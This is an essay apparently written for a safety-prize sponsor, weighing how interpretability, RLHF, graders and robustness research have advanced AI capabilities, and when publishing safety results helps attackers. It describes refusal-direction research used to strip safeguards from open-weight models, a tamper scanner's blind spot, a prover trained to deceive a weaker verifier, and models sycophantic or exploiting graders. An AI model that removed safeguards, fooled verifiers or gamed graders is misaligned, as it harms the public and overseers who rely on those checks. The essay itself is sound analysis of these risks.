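*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took the approach further. The paper reports using tasks based on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a network's computations, to identify three properties of attention that mattered: it changes what it does according to the input, it can connect any two points in a text, and it needs no extra parameters for longer texts. Hyena has all three but avoids comparing every pair of tokens. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, it scored 97.2%, compared with 0.6% for H3.

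Hyena also needed less computing power to train on ordinary language. At 355 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for a transformer of the same size. Training took 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations for Hyena and 4.77 × 10¹⁹ for the transformer, a saving of about 18%, which Poli and colleagues report as 20%. Their smaller comparison showed almost no saving.

Assuming that the computing power available to developers triples every year, a one-off saving of 18% would be worth very roughly two months of growth. This estimate applies only if the saving carries over to the largest models. The saving comes entirely from skipping attention's comparisons, so it shrinks as models get wider and grows as texts get longer. Interpretability research also accounts for only part of the saving, since much of Hyena's design came from signal processing.

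The tests may have been more useful than the efficiency gain. Poli and colleagues were surprised that designs ranked the same on their small tasks as on a large collection of real text. If that holds generally, researchers can reject a bad architecture after a small experiment instead of a large training run. The H3 results fit this pattern less well, because S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both small tasks but had worse perplexity.

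The most ambitious of these designs is Mamba. An older state space model updates its summary *h* with each new token *x* and produces an output *y*:

*hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ*, *yₜ = C hₜ*

Because *A*, *B* and *C* stay the same throughout the text, the model can't store one token and ignore the next. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) saw this weakness in two small tasks, the induction task and one in which a model must copy certain tokens that appear at random positions among filler. They solved this by calculating *B*, *C* and the size of each update from the current token, so that the model could keep some tokens and ignore others. Mamba then solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens. Gu and Dao report that a version with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on language and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

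Architecture researchers still use the induction task. *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (2024) calls it canonical in the field. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) uses it to question a design choice in models like Mamba, where the gate that controls what gets stored depends on the incoming token. It proves, for a simple one-dimensional case, that a model whose gate depends on its stored state can solve induction tasks that a model whose gate depends only on the input cannot. In small experiments, the input-gated models failed consistently, and models that used both kinds of information did best. The proof and small experiments don't yet show that this approach would improve large models.

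Interpretability researchers have also begun to study the new architectures. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) finds that Mamba needs a longer context than a transformer before it continues repeated patterns. Designers could try to fix this weakness next.

### How much credit does interpretability deserve?

The papers leave little doubt that the induction-heads work influenced these designs, but it is harder to say what would have happened without it. Associative recall is much older than the discovery of induction heads, as *Zoology* (2023) notes, and Mamba's copying task is a variation on one from 2016. Many teams were already looking for replacements for attention that needed less compute. They could have noticed without any interpretability research that state space models were bad at recall, although the Anthropic work gave them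 a reason to think that recall was important. The three designs are also not independent, because Tri Dao co-wrote all three papers. They show what one group of researchers and its collaborators did with the idea, and are weaker evidence of how readily other engineers use interpretability.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argues that H3 and Hyena will probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but that they are a reason to take the risk of publishing more seriously. A commenter replied that, as far as he knew, none of the earlier improvements that researchers had credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. He said that few clever additions to neural networks do last, and listed as exceptions residual connections (which let information skip past a layer), layer normalisation, and better ways of encoding a token's position. He also thought this rarity made the record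 hard to interpret, since a single idea that did last could have a very large effect.

That verdict dates from 2023 and may be out of date, because Gu and Dao published Mamba only in December of that year. Checking it means finding out whether developers use Mamba-like layers in their largest models, and whether those models would be worse or more expensive without them.

The public record probably also misses some cases, so we should treat the known ones as a minimum. Academics who design an architecture have good reason to cite the work that inspired them, but a company that uses an interpretability tool to find a fault in its training has less reason to tell its competitors. Even if it mentions the tool, it may not publish figures from before and after the fix.

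### Capability and reliability

These architectures improved general capability or reduced the computation needed for the same capability. Interpretability can also make a model more reliable without making it better at mathematics or programming. For example, researchers can find a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to some behaviour, then push the state along that direction while the model runs. Commenters on the H3 post cited this technique, called activation addition, as a rare example of interpretability leading to a new alignment method. They also mentioned a similar method that drew on a study of a network trained on the board game Othello. Developers can also train a model on signals read from its internals, as the interpretability company Goodfire has done.

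The commenters disagreed about which kind of gain was more common. One said that papers using interpretability for capabilities far outnumbered those using it for alignment, and blamed the breadth of the research. Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general, so anyone who wanted a better transformer could use its findings, whereas activation addition came from people who wanted to understand a model's values. He therefore advised researchers to study values, or something else with a direct use in alignment. Another commenter replied that broad research may reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, while a narrow project can solve only the problem it was built for.

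The distinction is not sharp, because a more reliable model can be easier to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that models whose decisions nobody can explain can't be used where the law requires an explanation. He also thinks interpretability can help scientists understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data. People could then do more with the model even though it would be no more capable.

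Several ways of making a network easier to understand, such as forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck, also tend to make it worse at its task. A prize for models that are interpretable by design might therefore cause less capability spillover than a prize for explaining existing models.

### A prize for explaining a whole model

Past cases give a sponsor little guidance on the Future Fund's idea of a prize for fully reverse engineering GoogLeNet. In the induction-heads case, researchers explained one circuit and other people turned it into a test. Nobody has seen what engineers would do with an explanation of a whole network, and the two sides of the 2023 dispute make different predictions about this.

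If the people who worry about this are right, a complete explanation of a network would be very useful to developers. They could remove parts that do nothing useful, or replace an inefficient learnt procedure with a few lines of ordinary code. They might also see why an ability took so long to develop in training, and teach it sooner. One researcher thought that alignment would require people to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he expected that knowledge to bring massive improvements.

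A complete explanation of a neural network could turn out to be a catalogue of millions of small rules, specific to that network, that designers could learn nothing from. Engineers might still make faster progress by trial and error, but that gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

Choosing an old model removes only part of the risk. An explanation of GoogLeNet would probably do little harm, since there is no demand for a better version of it, but the method used to produce the explanation could do more harm if it also worked on current models. Software that could explain any network in a week would be more useful to a developer than a method that took ten years of studying one network by hand. It would also do far more for alignment, so a sponsor who favored the manual work to reduce the risk would give up much of the benefit.

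Any useful method would reach frontier developers quickly, because many of the likely entrants work for them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from academia and non-profit groups.

A sponsor could gather better evidence by paying for partial explanations. After each award, it could give the explanation to one team of engineers but not another, and ask both to build the best model they can with the same computing power. If the first team's advantage grew as the explanations became more complete, the sponsor would have some warning before anyone won the main prize. The comparison would be noisy, and engineers might take years to see how to use an idea, although H3 appeared in the same year as the induction-heads work. A prize for only a complete explanation would provide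 no such warning and would give entrants a reason to withhold partial results.

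## Have oversight and robust-training research made AI systems more capable?

Oversight research has probably done more to advance AI capabilities than interpretability research. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. Robust training has often made models slightly worse at ordinary tasks, although a few methods have made them better.

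### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF trains a model to behave in ways that people prefer. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The robot learnt to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Christiano wanted a practical way to train AI on expensive human judgments because the more ambitious safety methods he had in mind would all need it.

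OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022 applied the idea to language in three steps. First, people write good answers to a sample of requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to each request and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the rankings:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

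If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the model after the first step. The second term penalises the current model for differing too much from that earlier model. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

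*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training even the largest InstructGPT model with human feedback took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

The small InstructGPT model contained no more knowledge than GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions, whereas InstructGPT was trained to answer. RLHF lowered the models' scores on several standard reading and translation tests until the researchers mixed in some of the original training text. RLHF therefore mostly made existing abilities easier to use and sell.

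OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method and released it in November 2022. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

### How much time did RLHF save AI developers?

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended that research less than two months after ChatGPT appeared. Christiano argued that researchers learn more about the flaws of a basic method by building it than by speculating about it, and that debate and similar methods share many components with RLHF. On whether RLHF had sped up AI development, he thought that it did little for companies' revenue at the time, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. He also worried that holding back useful methods would hide how capable models already were and make progress more abrupt when people found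 out. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

A critic commenting on the essay found this hard to believe after ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. He compared ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He added that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and that the public would soon have noticed the progress in language models anyway.

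Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano guessed that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. If RLHF was responsible for half of that effect, these guesses would put its *c*, the time by which it brought capabilities forward, between half a week and eight weeks. Nobody measured any of this, but few other safety results have even a guess at *c* in units of time.

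The evidence Christiano and the critic discussed didn't settle the matter. Christiano pointed to the modest difference between two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without. However, the one without it had apparently learnt by imitating answers that people had rated highly, so the comparison shows only what reinforcement learning added to human feedback. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he thought it commercially unviable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, but others in the discussion blamed poor training data.

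Another commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had neither costs nor benefits. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually. This is a good answer, but it applies to the costs as well as the benefits.

### Why a better judge gives a better training signal

RLHF can only be as good as the judgments behind it. If raters don't notice a bug in a long program, the reward model learns to give the program a high score, and the language model learns to write more programs like it. To help raters, OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people, trained models to write criticisms of code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' criticisms to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases, and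 the models caught more bugs than paid contractors did.

A better judge protects users because it lets them reject bad work. Developers can use the same judge to choose what the next model learns from. As an invented example, suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 20% of its attempts, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers but also 40% of the wrong ones. The proportion of accepted answers that are right is

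(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%

If a better judge accepts only 5% of the wrong answers, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct rises to 82%. This makes a user who sees only accepted answers much safer. It also gives a developer much cleaner data for training a new model, which may then get the problem right more than 20% of the time. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

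The size of the spillover depends on what the judge assesses. A judge that can find errors in legal arguments could help train a better legal assistant, but one that only recognises requests for bomb-making instructions would not.

### AI feedback and step-by-step grading

Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so researchers soon tried to replace some of it with feedback from AI. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of written principles. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, then learnt from the rewritten versions. It also compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, as in RLHF. People still supplied the judgments of helpfulness. The resulting model was less harmful and less evasive than one trained on human feedback alone,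 because it explained its objections instead of simply refusing.

Constitutional AI's direct effect on capabilities seems small. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's overview, claims that neither Constitutional AI nor RLHF has produced gains like those from training on mathematics and programming problems with answers a computer can check. The indirect effect may be larger, because a developer that can get judgments from a model can collect as many as its computing power allows. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a survey of work that serves both aims, already raised the question of how to extend the method from safety to the general quality of answers.

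Step-by-step grading, also called process supervision, improved performance more directly. A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by bad reasoning, and a grader that checks only the answer will reward that reasoning. The safety argument for grading each step is that the model learns reasoning that people have approved. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on 800,000 judgments of individual steps. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and had the grader choose one solution per problem.

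| How the researchers chose a solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Grader trained on individual steps | 78.2% |
| Grader trained on final answers only | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The researchers called this a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer, and here the method that seemed safer also performed better. The researchers published the 800,000 judgments so that others could build on them.

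It is less clear that other developers gained much from the publication. The experiment tested how well the grader chose among solutions, and the researchers didn't use the grades to train a better problem-solver. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-by-step grading among the approaches that had not worked well in developing its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to label steps automatically, and the model learnt to exploit the grader. R1 learnt its mathematics mostly from automatic checks of final answers. A reviewer relying only on the 2023 scores might have overestimated the spillover.

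### Provers and verifiers

Final answers are easy to check but don't help people who need to follow the reasoning. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), of OpenAI's superalignment team, tried to train a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in ways a weaker judge could check.

The strong model, called the prover, was pretrained with about a thousand times as much compute as the weak model, called the verifier. The researchers first trained the verifier to predict which of the prover's solutions were correct. They then assigned the prover one of two roles, rewarding it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier in the helpful role and for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier in the sneaky role. The researchers added the successful deceptions to the verifier's next round of training, so the prover had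 to find new ones. Training ended when the prover could no longer fool the verifier.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports a trade-off between accuracy and legibility. Training the model only to be correct produced the largest gain in accuracy, but people who checked its solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised solutions. Training with the prover-verifier game kept the solutions easy to check but produced only half the accuracy gain.

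The method therefore had a substantial alignment tax for anyone who wanted the prover. It also produced a verifier that was hard to fool, which a developer could use to train a different model without caring whether people could follow its solutions. A sponsor that assessed only the prover would miss this use. The experiment covered one kind of problem and needed known answers, so it doesn't show that such a verifier would work where nobody knows the answer.

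### Model-based graders in 2025 and 2026

Press reports in 2025 suggested that OpenAI had a grader that could judge a much wider range of answers. The company was using a "universal verifier" to rate answers even in subjective areas such as creative writing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarises a report by The Information. OpenAI had reportedly also used the verifier in the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

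Some people have connected this verifier with the superalignment team's prover-verifier work, and one forum reader thought it sounded more like a form of debate. The connection is plausible and, if true, would be a striking example of capability spillover, but it is still a rumour. The Decoder mentions no safety team, and OpenAI is not known to have confirmed the connection.

Published work provides better evidence that model-based graders can raise capabilities. For its DeepSeekMath-V2 model (2025), DeepSeek trained one grader to find faults in written proofs and another to check that the faults were real. It then used the grades to train a model to write proofs. With a lot of computing power to revise its work, the model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university competition. DeepSeek already had reason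 to build a good grader because it wanted better mathematics, so a safety prize for a similar grader might have brought capabilities forward by only a few months.

Graders can also help outside mathematics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge mark answers against a checklist written for each question. For a medical question, the checklist might include naming the likely diagnosis and telling the patient when to seek urgent help. A model trained on these marks scored up to about 30% higher on medical questions, in relative terms, than one trained on a single overall score.

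Checklists can also serve safety, because people can read them. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of human preferences and can pick up hidden biases, such as favoring sycophancy. The paper's method turns a reward model into a written rubric. A safety team could use the rubric to find a bad criterion, which a product team could then remove to train a more useful assistant.

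In some cases, the oversight tool is part of the product. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic code reviewer, developed with the team behind OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, because AI systems write more code than people can check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the tool reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The same Codex model served as both code writer and reviewer. If the reviewer is reliable, OpenAI's staff can safely accept more AI-written code, including code for building the next model.

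OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the result of years of research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The announcement is marketing and doesn't separate the contributions of each field, but it suggests that OpenAI sees alignment research as part of what makes its models worth buying.

### When safety training costs performance, and when it doesn't

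Research on adversarial examples provides some of the clearest measurements of an alignment tax. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained an image classifier to correctly label images that were altered throughout training to fool it. This raised its accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

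Two years later, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues used the same kind of training to improve accuracy on ordinary images. They suspected that altered and ordinary images interfered with each other in the layers that rescale a network's signals, so they gave each kind its own version of those layers. Training this way raised the accuracy of one of the best classifiers of the time by 0.7 percentage points. A reviewer who had approved the earlier work because it made classifiers less accurate would not have foreseen this use.

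The tax can also depend on model size. In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that RLHF made small language models worse at standard tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. A sponsor relying on an experiment with a small model could therefore expect a tax from a method that would improve a frontier model.

Whether a safety method reduces a model's performance also depends on what it is compared with. Older safety training often taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe completions, which teaches the model to be as helpful as it can while keeping its answer within safety limits. OpenAI observed better safety and "substantially higher overall helpfulness" than in models trained to refuse. Because this compares two safety methods, it doesn't show that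 safe completions made GPT-5 more helpful than it would have been with no safety training.

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate without protection, 87% accurate with the old defence, and 92% accurate with a new one. The new defence offers no accuracy gain to a company willing to sell the unprotected version, but a company whose customers insist on protection can now sell a product that is five percentage points more accurate. Both would find the new defence easier to adopt than the old one, which is what a safety prize should encourage. The Future Fund's idea of rewarding robust vision with no loss of average performance would favour methods like this, so pursuing it would mean accepting some commercial spillover in exchange for adoption.

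### Automating the search for safety methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested for side effects on capabilities as a small part of a search for safety methods. AI agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of small language models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

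For each fault, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods, trained a model for about half an hour at a time and shared their results. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% closed half of it. They took the geometric mean of the results from three to five safety tests for each fault, so a method with no improvement on just one test scored zero overall.

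The leading method for every fault also improved results on a safety test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and spent up to eight hours on an idea. The humans submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the humans could not revise their ideas. The agents' best result is also likely to be partly luck, because it was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

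To check for side effects, the researchers tested each trained model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. Many methods failed, including some proposed by humans. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check and achieved a safety score above zero. The alignment tax is therefore still a practical problem, at least for small models and methods that have not yet been refined.

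The check is less informative about spillover because it rejects methods only for losses. A method that made a model much better at mathematics would pass, as would one that changed nothing. A sponsor could adapt the experiment by also recording gains and adding harder tests, such as programming. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure.

The search system may have more spillover than the methods it found. It improves whatever score its users choose, and Chen and colleagues published the code. Someone could replace the safety tests with programming tests and have the agents search for better ways to train models to program. Frontier developers probably have similar systems already, so publishing the code may matter more to smaller groups.

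Automated safety work could also shorten the time between training a model and selling it. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If this works for safety more generally, developers will need less time and money to make a model acceptable to customers.

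All of this depends on tests that show whether a method worked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no such tests, and that automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned.

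## Which published safety results help attackers?

Published safety results help attackers most when they explain a safeguard that developers can no longer repair. The clearest case is research on refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. Developers can strengthen refusal in their next model, but they can't change the copies of older models that people have already downloaded.

A finding about why a safeguard works helps both defenders and attackers because it identifies what the safeguard depends on. Suppose an engineer reports that all of a bank's alarms run on one power cable. The bank can then protect that cable, but the report also saves a burglar the work of finding a weakness that already existed.

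### Refusal in open-weight models

Developers usually add refusal training late, after a model has acquired most of its knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may therefore still contain that information. In June 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* identified how chat models represent refusal in their internal computations. The finding became a basis for both attacks and defences, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of AI safety across languages. People soon built tools that use the finding to remove refusals from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

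10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models that people had stripped of refusals, by any technique, and published on the hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. The count excludes 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which are easier to run on ordinary computers. About 89 stripped models appeared each month until late 2025, when a programmer released a tool that automated the work. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

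The 2024 finding can't explain all of this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, found that the number of these models began to grow in April 2023, more than a year before the refusal paper, when people could already retrain a model to comply. The automated tool also accounts for only a little over half of recent production. Roughly 150 models a month are made in other ways, which is more than the monthly total before the tool appeared, so some of the growth would probably have happened without it.

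The number of stripped models is also a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended stripped models. An AI model classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its classifications against human judgments. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared and around the time stripped models became easier to install. The finding probably made stripping easier and increased the supply of stripped models, but it is unclear how much harm followed.

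Later research complicates the finding in ways that may help defenders. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal correspond to different patterns in a model's internal state. *Minionese* gives evidence that a model can still recognise a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. A company that runs its own model could try to use that recognition to trigger a separate safeguard.

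### Detecting tampered safety training

The same kind of internal measurement can reveal tampering. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner developed at Google Cloud. It gives a model 16 pairs of requests with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. It records the model's internal state for each request and measures how far apart the two groups lie, along the line that joins their averages:

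separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation

Safety training tends to push the groups apart. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and is rated critical below 2.0. The scanner repeats the test with pairs about hidden instructions and about requests that a model should refuse. An optional second test compares the measurements with those from a clean copy of the same model, so it can detect some changes that leave the groups well separated. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

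Messenger tried the first test on 14 models, some with their safety training intact, some with it stripped out and some that never had any. He set the thresholds using 13 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model in turn. The scanner's classification matched the expected label for 10 of the 14 models (71%). In two of the four mismatches, the classification fitted the model's behaviour better than the label did. One of these two models was regarded as an ordinary safety-trained model but complied with 95% of harmful requests.

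The other two were real misses. The second test caught one, but the other looked normal on both tests while complying with 97% of harmful requests. Messenger thinks measurements like his can't detect this kind of tampering. The measurements are also imprecise. The typical 95% confidence interval was about 3.4 standard deviations wide, more than twice the distance between the two thresholds.

The scanner could warn a company that someone has altered the model it is about to install. It does nothing to stop a person who strips a model on purpose, because that person has no reason to scan it. Hosting sites have some reason to scan their collections. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 stripped models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, which had flagged only 16.5% of them. But stripped models are so rare that false alarms would be a serious problem. If a scanner wrongly flagged 5%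 of the other models, it would raise about 34,000 false alarms, roughly three for every stripped model. Publishing the scanner may also help people design tampering that it misses.

### When does disclosure favour defence?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which publishing a result reduces misuse. It responds to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers who published similar models borrowed arguments from computer security that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often worked for software flaws but might not for AI.

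Attackers gain little from a result they would have found themselves or one they can't use. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A research paper mainly helps people near the top of that zone, while code helps people with less skill. In the refusal case, using the 2024 finding took some expertise, but the later tool required much less, and the number of people producing stripped models rose from about 640 to at least 1,055.

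Like attackers, defenders gain from a published result only if it is new to them and they can use it. How much they gain depends on how many people look for a fix, whether an effective one exists and how easily it spreads. Developers learned from the refusal research why their safeguard was fragile, though they were well placed to discover this themselves. The research did not provide a fix for models already in circulation.

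Researchers often argue that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would set this argument aside and ask what researchers would want the whole field to do. Their approach seems to conflict with comparing a result's effect to what would have happened anyway, which gives a single team the better forecast. But if every team relies on that comparison, each will publish because it expects the others to. A prize sponsor writes one rule for all entrants, so the question about the whole field suits it better.

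Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone rely on people's trust in familiar voices, which no software update will change. The argument is theoretical and leaves out the benefits of publication unrelated to security.

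### Why a patch spreads and model weights don't come back

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and publishes after a delay, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Repairing a website is even easier, since a single change protects every visitor.

Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

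A company can replace a faulty version of a model that it runs on its own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

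OpenAI could publish a repaired gpt-oss-120b, but someone who wanted the model's help with a crime would keep the old one. This is the main difference from ordinary software, whose owner is usually the likely victim of a flaw and so wants the patch. Removing a model from a website doesn't help much either. Hugging Face no longer hosts the models of one prolific redistributor, but 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate elsewhere.

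A fix can therefore apply only to future models, and researchers are still looking for a good one. Some have tried to train models to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing these methods often report resistance to retraining on thousands of examples, but that the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of retraining when other researchers tested them.

Filtering the training data looks more promising, because an attacker can't unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. Filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but one version did not work for gpt-oss. In one experiment, it used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if somebody gives it a textbook containing the answers. The *International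 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls filtering more robust than other approaches but describes protection for open-weight models as immature overall.

A prize for filtering training data would carry less risk of helping attackers than a prize for explaining how models refuse requests. If the winner published the filtering method, an attacker would learn what had been left out of the training data, but would still have to train the model on it.

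### Kerckhoffs's principle as a prize rule

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography. One of its rules, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a secure system should stay secure when its design is known. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* explains that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public.

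Secrecy can still be useful under the principle. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but the mistake is to rely on hiding it. The principle also doesn't oblige anyone to publish. *WaveFake* (2021), a dataset for detecting fake audio, invokes it to defend releasing detection research, but the principle covers only what designers should assume about their opponents. A sponsor could give the full design of a defence to a team of testers and see whether it survives, without making the design public.

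*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that people testing a defence against adversarial examples know how it works and design attacks specifically against it. Most defences proposed by then had failed soon after publication, often because their inventors had tried only standard attacks. A prize that skipped this kind of testing would probably pay for many defences that didn't work.

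The principle was designed for ciphers, however, and a model has no short key that its owner can keep secret and change. If a cipher's key leaks, its users can choose another and keep the same algorithm. A model's refusals depend on its learnt parameters, and replacing those means more training. Carlini and colleagues would allow a defence to keep a secret only if its owner can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A model's parameters don't meet the first condition and may not meet the second. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that publishing a model's design and parameters makes strictly stronger attacks possible, so openness is riskier here than in cryptography.

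Some researchers have tried to protect models with a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed an image classifier that uses a secret key to process images, although its method is public. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector of adversarial examples with a similar key, which its owner can change after an attack. Both defences need the key to stay secret. A company can keep it on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model with such a defence would also get the key.

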